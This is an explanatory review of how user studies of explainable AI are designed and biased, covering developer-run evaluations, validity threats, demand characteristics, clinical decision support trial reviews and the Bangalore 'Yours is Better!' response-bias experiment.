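# User Studies of Explainable AI: Developer-Run Evaluations, Sources of Bias and Study Design

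## What a user study of an explanation measures and how its result can be wrong

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make the outputs of machine learning models understandable to the people who use or oversee them. It mainly develops explanation methods, which are procedures that produce information about why a model gave a certain output. Because that information is meant for people, researchers test it in user studies, where participants use or judge an explanation and the researchers record their answers or performance. Often the researchers have built the explanation method themselves, which makes the test a developer-run evaluation, and the participants may know them or guess what they hope to find. How much this can distort the result depends on what the study measures and how its conclusion could be false.

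A bank might use a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will not repay a loan. The average applicant scores 18%. For one applicant, the loan officer sees a risk of 31% and advice to refuse the loan, because the bank's cut-off is 25%. Below the score, the officer sees the three features that the model uses: high debt relative to income (+9 points), two missed payments (+7) and four years with the same employer (−3). Together they account for the 13-point difference between this applicant's score and the average. An explanation like this, which gives each input feature a score for how much it moved the model's output, is called a feature attribution. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers, in which feature attributions were the most common type of explanation. The bank wants to know whether the explanation helps its loan officers.

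### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers still sort such tests using a three-level scheme from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017).

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no participants and uses a formula as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. The bank's analysts might count the features on the screen, on the assumption that fewer are easier to read, or blank out the top feature and check that the score changes. This is cheap, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think it appropriate once experiments with people have validated that type of explanation, or while a method is still immature. But automated metrics typically diverge from the results of user studies, according to Müller (2024), whose *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images, usually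 drawn as a heat map over the picture.

In human-grounded evaluation, people do a proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for the one the explanation is meant to support. For example, members of the public might look at loan applications on a website and predict the model's advice. A proxy task costs less and lets researchers recruit hundreds of people.

In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task with real data. For example, the bank's own officers decide on applications with the model's output on the screen. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept a shortened version of the task if domain experts do it. They suggest a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by another human would help. Few researchers have the resources for all this. Those who use a proxy task instead assume that its result carries over to the real task, and Rong and colleagues warn that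 even slight differences between the two may invalidate the finding.

### What researchers record

Forward simulation is a common test of whether people understand a model. Participants predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. An officer who understands the bank's model should be able to predict from an application that the model will advise refusal. But officers who can see the three scores while they predict can add 9, 7 and −3 to 18 and get the answer without learning anything about the model. A stricter version shows the scores only in a practice round, then tests the officers on new applications without the scores. In related tasks, participants say what would have to change for the model to approve the loan, or when the model is likely to be mistaken.

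Decision accuracy measures whether the officer approved loans that customers went on to repay and refused the others. The time people take is also easy to record, but only 14.7% of the studies in Müller's review analysed it, while 77.9% analysed accuracy at the task. Some of the studies that analysed time found that saliency maps slowed people down.

A study needs to count reliance on wrong advice separately, because it can change while accuracy stays the same. Suppose three groups of loan officers judge the same 40 past loans with known outcomes, and the model's advice is right on 32 and wrong on 8. The (invented) averages per officer are as follows.

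| What the officers see | Followed right advice (of 32) | Followed wrong advice (of 8) | Correct decisions (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application only | no advice | no advice | 28 |
| Application and score | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Application, score and three features | 30 | 6 | 32 |

With the score alone, an officer makes 28 correct decisions by following good advice and 4 by overruling bad advice. With the features, the numbers are 30 and 2. Accuracy is the same, but officers who see the features follow the advice more often and, as the last row shows, catch fewer of the model's errors, which is worrying if they are there to catch them. A similar effect appeared with real participants in an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 people, summarised in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025). People who saw an explanation with each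 recommendation were more likely to accept the recommendation, even when it was wrong.

The measured effect of an explanation depends on what it is compared with. The incremental effect of an explanation is the change in an outcome when researchers add it to the same AI output that others see without it. In this example, the incremental effect on correct decisions is zero, since the figure is 32 both with and without the explanation. A team that compared the full screen with unaided officers would accurately report a rise from 28 to 32, but most readers would credit the explanation with a gain that came from the score. Müller cites a review by Schemmer and colleagues that found this pattern across studies. People given AI with explanations did better than people working without any AI, but no better than people given the AI without explanations.

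Researchers also ask participants to rate their trust or satisfaction, using either a full questionnaire or a single statement to agree or disagree with. These ratings are easy to collect but predict behaviour poorly. Rong and colleagues report that users may say they trust a model and then not follow its suggestions, and they advise researchers to collect both ratings and behavioural data.

For any measure, researchers must decide who sees which version. In a between-subjects design, each officer works in only one condition, so one group gets the score and another gets the score with the features. In a within-subjects design, every officer works in both conditions, one after the other. Each officer's results are compared with their own, so the study needs fewer people, which helps when participants are busy specialists. However, practice and fatigue carry over from one condition to the next,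 and participants who see both versions can work out which one is new.

Rong and colleagues report that slightly more than 55% of the user studies they surveyed used between-subjects designs, around 30% used within-subjects designs, and about 15% mixed the two. The choice of design can determine the result. In one study they list, explanations had a significant effect on perceived fairness within subjects but not between subjects. The difference may only reflect the greater statistical power of within-subjects comparisons, but it is also what one would expect if participants had guessed the purpose of the comparison.

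### Four kinds of validity, and a failure of each

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, define "validity" as the approximate truth of an inference. They apply the term to a study's conclusions rather than its design, so one experiment at the bank can support one claim but not another. They describe four kinds of threat to validity, meaning reasons why a study's conclusion may be false even though its data are real.

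Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the treatment and the outcome vary together, and how strongly. Suppose ten officers see the features, ten do not, and each judges forty loans. The 400 decisions in each group are not independent, because a cautious officer tends to be cautious on every loan. If a tenth of the variation in decisions lies between officers, the usual correction divides 400 by 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.1 = 4.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 82 independent decisions. An analyst who treats all 400 as independent may therefore mistake noise for a real difference between the groups. Only 52.9% of the XAI studies in Müller's review reported any statistical analysis of how well people performed.

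Internal validity concerns whether the explanation caused the difference in performance. Suppose every loan officer judges twenty loans with the score alone in the morning and another twenty with the score and the explanation's features after lunch, and does better after lunch. The improvement could come from practice or from an easier second batch. Randomising which condition comes first and which batch is used for each condition would deal with both problems.

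A study has construct validity if it measures what its researchers say it measures. The officers rate "I understand why the model gave this score" six out of seven, and the team writes that the features help officers understand the model. But the team has measured how well the officers feel they understand it. Rong and colleagues describe work by Chromik and colleagues in which people consistently lowered their ratings of their own understanding once they had to apply it. According to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), very few studies in human-computer interaction check whether a question measures the construct it is supposed to measure.

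External validity concerns whether the causal relationship holds for other people, settings, treatments and measures. The features might help 300 online workers who have never granted a loan, spend half a minute on each case and lose nothing when they are wrong. They might not help a loan officer with ten years' experience, who may already have spotted the missed payments. In Müller's review, at least 61.8% of the studies used laypeople and 8.8% used experts in the relevant domain. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) makes the same criticism of the wider field and adds that crowd workers may not behave as real users would.

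No study design maximises all four types of validity. Shadish and colleagues note that a more varied group of participants improves external validity but weakens statistical conclusion validity, because it produces noisier data. Randomised experiments often improve internal validity but weaken external validity.

### Cues for participants, choices for researchers

Shadish and colleagues open their account of validity with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to the researchers' subtle signals to start and stop. Human participants can infer far more, including what the researchers hope to find. Cues in a study that reveal this are called demand characteristics.

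The classic treatment is Orne (1962), *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, which opens with a remark from 1908 about the subject's "cheerful willingness to assist the investigator in every possible way". Orne (1979) looked back on that article in *This Week's Citation Classic* and described the subject as an active participant whose perception of the whole situation may profoundly affect how they behave. This work is general psychology and predates XAI by decades, but it should apply well enough to XAI user studies, because the effect requires only a participant who can guess the hoped-for result and would like to help.

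Both are likely at the bank. Someone from the analytics team opens the session by saying "we have built a new screen and would like to know if it helps", and the officers have lunch with that team. The cue can shift the result without anyone cheating, and how far depends on the measure. An officer who wants to be kind can give the new screen a six instead of a four, or follow the model's advice more often, which raises the agreement rate that some researchers read as trust. Wanting to be kind is less help to an officer working out which of forty borrowers repaid, though it may make the officer try harder when the new screen is up. So a finding about accuracy deserves more confidence than one about satisfaction when the participants know whose work they are judging.

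Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices of task, baseline, measure, exclusions and analysis that can tilt a result without dishonesty. The choice of task alone can do this. Rong and colleagues cite an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which having participants manipulate the input revealed differences between explanations that forward simulation had hidden. The baseline matters at least as much. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found many evaluations that only asked participants whether a method was explainable, or had them choose between the researchers' own explanation and one that was plainly worse, with grammatical errors or flawed logic. Exclusions and analysis can also tilt the result. The bank's team could drop officers who rushed, or report only the loans on which the model was wrong.

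With five measures and two baselines, the team has ten comparisons. If the features had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Measures taken from the same officers overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Experimental psychology has had the same problem. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, recalls that before the mid-2010s the field had small samples, barely significant results, unpublished failed experiments, and analyses flexible enough to allow several attempts at a finding. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated published psychology studies, 36% replicated.

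Psychologists responded in part with preregistration, which means publishing a dated record of the hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting data. This commits a team to its exclusions and analysis, but the team can still preregister an easy task or a weak baseline.

### Who runs the study and who takes part in it

Evaluators and participants can each bias a user study if they have a stake in its outcome, and making one group independent does not make the other independent. Researcher independence means that the evaluators have no authorship, money or career stake in the method doing well. Participant independence means that the participants have no tie to the evaluators or the method that would make them favour the method.

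Suppose the bank hires a university group that has never worked on explanation methods, and the group tests the screen on the bank's own officers, several of whom helped to design it. The group is independent and can pick a fair baseline and analyse the data impartially, but some of the satisfaction ratings will still come from officers who are partly rating their own work.

If the analytics team recruits officers from other banks through an agency and does not tell them who built what, these participants have no obligation to the team. But the team still picks the forty loans, the comparison and the measure, and decides what to write up. Recruiting strangers also does not entirely remove demand characteristics, because participants can still guess which screen is new and may want to be helpful.

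A researcher can be independent in this sense without being neutral. Someone who has built a rival explanation method, for example, has no stake in the bank's screen doing well but may have one in it doing badly. The team that built the screen knows best what it is for and may design the most sensible task. Its stake doesn't make its result false, but is a reason to look harder at the choices it made.

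Readers often cannot tell who the participants were, because many of the papers that Suh and colleagues examined do not disclose participants' expertise, workplace, education or relationship to the authors. Suh and colleagues ask how to interpret a favourable verdict without knowing the participants' "potential motivations to call an XAI technique 'good'". They also saw several evaluations with only two or three domain experts, and suspect that this is because experts who are not already working on the tool are hard to find.

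### How much evidence there is

There are few user studies relative to the number of explanation methods. Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Of these, 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people. The team read those 253 and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported some kind of human study, which is 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of all the papers found.

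The 0.7% figure is too low, because a paper whose title and abstract do not mention its user study would never have reached the reading stage. Müller, who searched for user studies of saliency maps, found that abstracts often leave them out. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Even if all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be only about 3%. Nauta and colleagues, whom Suh and colleagues cite, surveyed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found user studies in one in five. The share depends heavily on which papers one counts, but on any of these counts most papers about explanations contain no test on people.

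The studies that do exist are often weak. Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the 607 papers lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations (which look like explanations but carry no useful information about the output). Their participants and settings also differ greatly from real use. A missing baseline is a serious flaw because, in the bank example above, the conclusion depended on the middle row of the table. Of the 128 human studies that Suh and colleagues found, 13 did not report the number of participants and 3 gave only an approximate number. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) lists similar gaps: missing data on participants, unclear procedures and unspecified measures.

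Studies like these predictably give mixed results. Rong and colleagues found that explanations tend to increase people's sense that they understand a model, but have both positive and negative effects on tested understanding. About half of the papers that compared explanations with none, or with random ones, found an increase in trust. In Müller's review, 47 studies compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of these, 55.3% reported a benefit, 70.2% a null effect and 29.8% a negative effect. The figures overlap because one study can report several outcomes, and Müller cautions against reading much into them, since they show only that an effect occurred somewhere in a study. The most dependable benefit across these reviews is in how well people think they understand, which is also the kind of measure that a cooperative participant can most easily inflate.

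Müller again comes closest to counting who ran the studies. The user study was an add-on to evaluate a technical innovation in 51.9% of the 52 publications and the main contribution in 48.1%. Such an add-on is almost by definition a developer-run evaluation. Müller sorted the outcomes by task, AI performance, explanation method, images, participants and comparison condition, but not by whether the people who ran the study had built the method.

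## Clinical decision support trials, where developers report success more often

Reviewers of clinical software have sorted studies by who ran them, which Müller did not do for studies of explanations. Their counts are the most direct numerical evidence on developer-run evaluation. The evidence is about programs that advise doctors and nurses, usually based on guidelines or expert opinion, and not about explanations of AI models. Reviews from 2005 and 2013 found that trials succeeded much more often when the program's developers helped run them. A review from 2020, which measured success differently, found no such advantage.

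### Success rates with and without the developers

A clinical decision support system matches a patient's details to stored medical knowledge and produces advice for that patient. Some systems remind a doctor that a vaccination is overdue, while others calculate a dose of the blood thinner warfarin. In a typical trial, some doctors or practices get the system and the rest work as usual.

Garg, Adhikari and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance*, collected 100 controlled trials from 1973 to 2004, 88 of them randomised. They counted a system as successful if it significantly improved at least half of the outcomes that the trial measured. Of the 97 trials that looked at practitioner performance, such as whether doctors ordered the recommended tests, 62 (64%) succeeded. Where the authors had also built the software, the figure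 was 51 of 69 trials, or 74%. Where they had not, it was 5 of 18, or 28%. (The other ten trials are in neither group.)

The team had predicted this difference before analysing the data. Of its seven predictions, the only other one that held up was that systems do better when they prompt the user automatically. The result (P = 0.001) would remain significant after correction for seven tests. The team also scored each trial's methods out of ten, on criteria such as how it formed the groups and how objectively it measured outcomes. Adjusting for these scores barely changed the result. The weak point is the small outside group, whose five successes in 18 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 13% to 51%.

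In *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013) examined the question again using 162 randomised trials. The paper shares three authors and some of its trials with the 2005 review, so it is more a refinement than an independent replication.

The new review counted a system as effective if it significantly improved either the process of care (what clinicians do) or patient outcomes (what happens to patients). The improvement had to be in the outcome reported as primary, or in at least half of the primary outcomes if there were several. If the reviewers could not identify a primary outcome, the system had to improve at least half of all reported outcomes. By this definition, 94 of the 162 systems (58%) were effective.

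The reviewers then used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of a yes-or-no result while holding the others constant. They chose six characteristics in advance and asked the original trialists to comment on them. They dropped two that showed no clear association with success and kept the other four in the final model, which used the 150 trials with enough data.

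| Characteristic | Odds ratio for success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The system's developers evaluated it | 4.35 | 1.66 to 11.44 |
| Practitioners must give a reason for overriding the advice | 11.23 | 1.98 to 63.72 |
| Patients also receive advice | 2.77 | 1.07 to 7.17 |
| Advice appears inside an electronic charting or ordering system | 0.37 | 0.17 to 0.80 |

### What an odds ratio of 4.35 means

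The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a trial run by outsiders has a 40% chance of success, its odds are 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.35 gives odds of about 2.9 for a similar trial run by the developers. Dividing these odds by one plus the odds (2.9 / 3.9) converts them back to a chance of about 74%.

So the developers' trial is a little less than twice as likely to succeed, not 4.35 times as likely. At the lower end of the interval, 1.66, the 40% would become 53%, and at the upper end, 11.44, it would become 88%, so the advantage could be modest or large. The advantage also depends on how often outsiders succeed. If they already succeeded 80% of the time, an odds ratio of 4.35 would raise the figure only to 95%.

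Garg and colleagues had estimated an odds ratio of 6.6 after adjusting for methods, with an even wider interval of 1.7 to 26.7.

### Why developers' trials might succeed more often

Roshanov and colleagues offer several explanations, which have very different implications for anyone deciding whether to buy the software.

One possible explanation is publication bias, in which studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Developers have an obvious reason not to publish a failed trial of their own system. But publication bias would have to be severe to explain the whole gap in the 2005 figures. If the developers' true success rate were 28%, like the outsiders', their 51 successes would have come from about 184 trials, 133 of them failures. Only 18 failures were published, so about 115 would be missing. If the true rate were 50% for both groups, which the 18 outside trials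 are too few to rule out, only 33 failures would be missing. Researchers could test for this bias by taking lists of trials drawn up before the results were known, such as registries, ethics approvals and grant records, and checking whether developers publish a smaller share of their failures than outsiders do. However, few of the oldest trials would be in a registry.

Developers may also overstate their findings. Both reviews relied largely on what trialists reported, and the 2013 definition gives a lot of weight to the outcome reported as primary. If a team measured five outcomes and labelled the best one "primary" afterwards, its system would count as effective. Comparing each report with its original protocol would reveal the change, and an outside analyst could rerun the analysis on the raw data without knowing who had built the system.

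A developer can also get a favourable result honestly, by designing a trial that is likely to show one, for example by choosing an outcome that is easier to improve. In the six earlier reviews from which Roshanov and colleagues took their trials, systems improved the process of care in 52–64% of studies, but improved patients' health in only 15–31% of the studies that measured it. A trial that only measures whether doctors follow the prompts is therefore more likely to favour the system, especially if the doctors are colleagues who want it to succeed. Some design choices that favour the system are good practice, such as recruiting enough patients to detect a real effect. Reviewers could record each trial's outcomes, setting and sample size, then check how much of the developers' advantage remains among trials of similar design.

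The most innocent explanation is that developers know how to install their system and fit it into clinical work. If so, the benefit is real, but a hospital that buys the software without its developers may not get it. Garg and colleagues mention better technical support, training and on-site promotion, and note that most of the systems were "home grown". One example is the record system at Wishard Memorial Hospital in Indianapolis, which accounted for 16 of the 162 trials in the 2013 review. Its developers had been refining it since the 1970s, and few outside teams could match that experience.

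To separate developers' know-how from bias, researchers would need to vary who installs a system independently of who evaluates it. Developers would install the same system at some hospitals and outsiders at others, and each group of hospitals would be split evenly between developer and outside evaluators. Higher success where developers installed the system would probably reflect know-how, while higher success where they evaluated it would suggest bias. The 2013 review had no comparison like this, and even the amount of training users received and the usability of the systems could not be assessed.

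Randomisation within a trial gives good reason to believe that the system caused the change in care at that hospital. But nobody randomly assigned systems to be evaluated by developers or by outsiders. If developers mostly ran trials in keen teaching hospitals and outsiders in overstretched clinics, the comparison between the two groups would be confounded even if every trial had high internal validity. Randomisation also does not correct for unpublished trials. Roshanov and colleagues therefore say that their analysis of randomised trials "remains observational".

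### Later reviews of clinical software

*A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) included 66 studies that directly compared decision support with and without a particular factor, which avoided comparisons between unrelated trials. Developer involvement was not among the 14 factors covered.

Their results do, however, affect how far to trust the 2013 regression. Its largest odds ratio, 11.23, was for making practitioners justify overriding the advice. But in the direct comparisons, requiring users to respond to advice made little or no difference to whether they followed recommended practice. The difference was 0.1 percentage points in the one trial in the main analysis and a median of −2.0 points in three others. Automatic advice dropped out of the regression, but in three direct comparisons it improved adherence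 by a median of 22.2 points. The evidence on both factors is of low certainty. Van de Velde and colleagues suggest that such mismatches may arise because the reviews included different studies, or because systems tend to combine features, so that a regression attributes one feature's effect to another. The estimate for developers comes from the same regression and could be wrong for the same reason.

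Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, tested whether developer involvement was associated with the size of the benefit. They pooled 122 trials with over 1.2 million patients and measured how much each system raised the percentage of patients who received the recommended care. The average gain was 5.8 percentage points. In 62 of the trials, the investigators had developed the system. Gains in those trials were 1.5 points smaller than in the other 60, with a 95% interval from 5.1 points smaller to 2.0 points larger. This is consistent with no difference and makes a large advantage for developers unlikely in these trials.

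The conflict with the earlier reviews may be partly due to the measure. Those reviews counted how many trials reached statistical significance, while Kwan and colleagues averaged the size of the improvement across all the eligible care processes in a trial. Reporting the best outcome as the primary one would add a success to the 2013 count but would have much less effect on the 2020 average. The two results could both be true if developers' systems are no better than others but developers are more likely to get a significant primary result.

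The reviews also covered different trials. The 2020 review included only on-screen tools inside the record system that doctors already used, and 72% of its comparisons dated from 2009 or later. It left out standalone programs, which had done better in the 2013 analysis and may depend more on having their developers nearby. It also compared developers with others without adjusting for any other characteristic, so this comparison too could be confounded. The three reviews support the conclusion that developers reported success more often in trials up to about 2010. They provide much weaker evidence that developers' trials showed larger improvements, or that the pattern continues.

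The 2020 review found one possible sign of publication bias. Trials with fewer patients than the median reported gains 3.7 points larger than the other trials did, as one would expect if small trials with disappointing results often go unpublished. But smaller trials may also have used more intensive support, and the finding covers all trials, not only those run by developers.

### Meta-analyses of explanation studies

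The closest equivalent for explainable AI is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It pools 33 studies from 27 articles in which people made classification decisions, such as whether a review is genuine. Haag reports effects as standardised mean differences, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If people's accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points around the average, an effect of 0.1 is a difference of one percentage point.

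People who had AI advice with explanations did considerably better than people with no help, by 0.52. The incremental effect of the explanation, measured against people who had the same kind of advice without one, was only 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). The review by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) that Müller cites found a similarly small effect, but it covered only nine articles, probably too few for the effect to reach significance.

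Haag then rated each study's risk of bias with a standard tool for randomised trials. The tool covers how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they departed from the planned treatment, whether data are missing, how they measured the outcome and whether they reported results selectively. The incremental effect of explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

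This suggests that weaker studies make explanations look better than they are, but only four of the 33 studies were at high risk of bias. The comparison with unaided people showed no such pattern, and if anything the effect was larger in the low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37). Haag also rated a study as low risk if its only fault was a missing protocol, because many fields rarely preregister. This is understandable, but it means that researchers in some of the low-risk studies could have chosen their analysis after seeing the data.

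Haag found no sign of publication bias using Egger's test, which checks whether small studies report systematically larger effects than large ones. The test would not detect failures that researchers withheld regardless of sample size, and it does not measure whether developers withhold more than others.

Risk of bias is a poor substitute for developer status, because a developer can randomise properly, follow the plan and report everything, yet still pick a task that suits the method. None of the tool's five areas covers the choice of task. Haag compared subgroups only by risk of bias and type of explanation, not by who had built the method. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of 74 studies of people working with AI, modelled the results on whether participants received explanations and whether they learned the correct answers as they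 went along, neither of which concerns the evaluators. These two analyses and Müller's review leave explainable AI without a counterpart to the 74% and 28% in clinical software.

A reviewer could start by recording, for each of Haag's 33 studies, whether the team had developed what it tested. This would take some care, because a team may test somebody else's explanation method on a screen it designed itself, and so have a stake in only one of them. A bigger problem is that Haag excluded 82 reports for lacking a suitable control group, and these may well include many of the small user studies that developers add to technical papers. An analysis of the remaining studies could find no developer effect simply because the developers' weakest evaluations had been excluded.

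Until someone does this, the clinical results give reason to suspect bias in explanation studies but do not show how large it is. Publication bias and favourable design choices could affect explanation studies just as easily. The innocent explanation can account for less of any difference, since a half-hour online experiment does not depend on years of local support, although developers may still write better instructions for their own method. Clinical trials also usually count outcomes such as tests ordered and drugs prescribed, whereas many explanation studies ask participants for their opinion, which is easier to sway.

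## The Bangalore phone experiment, where participants preferred what the interviewer had made

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured how far people's opinions shift when they know whose work they are judging. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India, about video players on mobile phones. The study did not involve AI, but the researchers knew the right answer, which is rare in explanation studies, because they had made the two players either identical or plainly unequal.

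### The same clip on two phones

The participants were 250 auto rickshaw drivers, who typically earned $5 to $10 a day, and 200 students at an elite graduate institute. In the first experiment, with 100 men from each group, an interviewer played each man a 21-second music video on two identical smartphones, in random order. She introduced herself as a computer scientist, pointed to one phone and said it used "my new player". She then asked for his honest opinion on which video looked better, if either, and why. Each interview took two or three minutes.

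Of the 200 men, 103 preferred her player, 41 preferred the other and 56 said that the two looked the same, which was the correct answer. The headline result, that people were 2.5 times as likely to prefer the interviewer's product, is 103 divided by 41 and leaves out the 56 who answered correctly. Of all 200, just over half chose her player and about a fifth chose the other. Chance would very rarely produce such an imbalance between identical phones (P < 0.001).

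The two interviewers were graduate students. One was a white English speaker who had been in Bangalore for about a month, and the other had grown up in the neighbourhood. The local interviewer translated when the foreign interviewer spoke with the drivers.

| Interviewer and participants | Her player | Other player | Same | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign with translator, drivers | 35 | 7 | 8 | 5.0 |
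| Foreign, students | 25 | 11 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Local, drivers | 19 | 9 | 22 | 2.1 |
| Local, students | 24 | 14 | 12 | 1.7 |

The preference for the foreign interviewer's player was significant in both groups. The preference for the local interviewer's player was not significant among drivers (P = 0.06) or students (P = 0.10) separately, but it was significant when Dell and colleagues pooled the two groups (P = 0.01).

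It is less clear that the two interviewers' results differed. Among drivers who chose a phone, the gap between 5.0 and 2.1 was not significant (P = 0.13). But this test also ignores the "same" answers, which 22 drivers gave to the local interviewer and only 8 to the foreign one. Including "same" as a third answer in a chi-squared test gives P ≈ 0.003.

### A visibly worse clip

For the second experiment, Dell and colleagues reduced one clip to about a twenty-eighth of its pixels and half its frame rate. In some interviews, the interviewer said the phone with the worse clip was hers. In the others, she used the same script without the phrases that linked her to either phone.

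| Participants | Who claimed the worse clip | Chose worse clip | Chose better clip | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

In all three comparisons with the neutral script, the interviewer's claim significantly raised the share of participants who chose the worse clip. The students were harder to sway, and most still chose the better clip, but ten chose the worse clip, compared with one under the neutral script.

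The paper's abstract slightly overstates the data by describing the worse product as preferred. Among the drivers who spoke to the foreign interviewer, the split of 27 against 19 is compatible with no preference (P = 0.24). The experiment does establish the large shift from 4 to 27. Neither interviewer could have shown from her 50 drivers that the better clip was better, since the local interviewer's split of 18 against 29 was not significant either (P = 0.11). A developer in that position could easily keep working on an inferior product.

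The difference between the interviewers was just significant this time (P = 0.049), but counting "same" as a third answer raises P to about 0.13. In both experiments, then, whether the difference is significant depends on how the analyst treats the "same" answers, an example of researcher degrees of freedom. The foreign interviewer drew more favourable answers from drivers both times, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain. It may come from her higher social status, the presence of a second person or both, and the design cannot separate these.

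The men's reasons were often detailed. One student, who had just watched two identical clips, told the interviewer "You are having a better frame rate" and then discussed the resolution. Dell and colleagues conclude that participants seemed to believe what they said and were not just being polite. This fits the argument in *Sixty years after Orne’s American Psychologist article* that people form beliefs from the cues in a study that can change the outcome. The comments don't prove that participants were sincere, because a polite person can also invent a reason. But if many were sincere, asking for honesty will not remove the bias, and the Bangalore script already included that request.

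### Old and new versions of the same product

The interviewer called the player both "my" and "new", so some of the men may have been responding to its novelty and not to her. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, tested the word "new" without an interviewer claiming to have made anything. Their 48 participants used pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The products in each pair worked identically and differed only in superficial features, such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". The researchers balanced which version got which label and which came first.

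Up to 77% of participants preferred the "new" version, depending on the product. Ratings of the search engine were up to 7.1% higher under the "new" label. Participants rated their preferred chatbot up to 11.6% higher than the other, but people give higher ratings to what they prefer, so this figure doesn't directly measure the label's effect.

Performance changed less, and more in errors than in speed. Participants missed 9.7% fewer targets with the "new" mouse than with the "old" one, and error rates on the "new" keyboard were up to 7.2% lower. The label also affected the judgments of participants who were comfortable with new technology.

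The label may not have completely isolated the effect of novelty, because participants in a university study could guess that the researchers were more interested in the "new" version. This hardly matters for a study of explanations, since the phrase "our new explanation" signals both novelty and the researchers' interest.

Performance can change too. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) describes an experiment in which people who believed they were testing a research-based keyboard typed better and rated the experience more highly. They may have tried harder, and extra effort could also slightly improve accuracy in an explanation study.

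### Why online studies find smaller effects

Attempts to produce demand effects online have mostly failed. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with over 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. On average, this did not change the results, even when the researchers also paid people to give answers that fitted the hypothesis.

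One possible reason is that participants were not paying attention, as Gaurav Sood argues in *Hey! Participants in survey experiments aren’t paying attention* (2019). People who have not taken in a hypothesis cannot help to confirm it; the information about the hypothesis raised the share of participants who could identify it by at most 25 percentage points, and often by less than 10.

Inattention cannot be the whole explanation, however. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 2,254 people. Telling participants the hypothesis did change what they believed the study was about, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed participants' behaviour, judgments or attitudes.

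Mummolo and Peterson also point out that, unlike in face-to-face research, online participants can't read a researcher's reactions, and in most survey experiments they see only one version of the material, so they would have to work out what the other group saw. The Bangalore participants met the woman who said she had made the player and compared both versions directly. When the clips were identical, they had only her claim to go on, whereas people usually bring some views of their own to a political question.

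Meeting a researcher may not be enough by itself to bias participants' answers. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* compared a laboratory with two online platforms, using standard economics tasks and strong hints about the desired answer, and found that participants responded very little to the hints in all three settings. The hints never reversed or eliminated a real effect, but in larger online samples they produced some false positives where the true effect was zero. This matters for studies of explanations, whose incremental effect on decisions is often close to zero.

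Across psychology, *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 effects from 52 studies in which researchers deliberately gave participants cues about the hypothesis. The cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations on average. That is small, but more than twice the 0.09 that Haag found for adding an explanation to AI advice, though the two figures come from different tasks and measures and can't be subtracted. A similar new study would probably find an effect between 0.89 standard deviations towards the hypothesis and 0.46 against it, so demand characteristics can hide a real benefit as well as create a false one.

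### Which explanation studies are most at risk

A user study most resembles the Bangalore experiment when a developer sits beside a participant for a short session, shows two explanations, calls one "our new explanation" and asks which is clearer. An online experiment in which each person sees one version and decides on loan applications is much more like the studies that found little or no effect.

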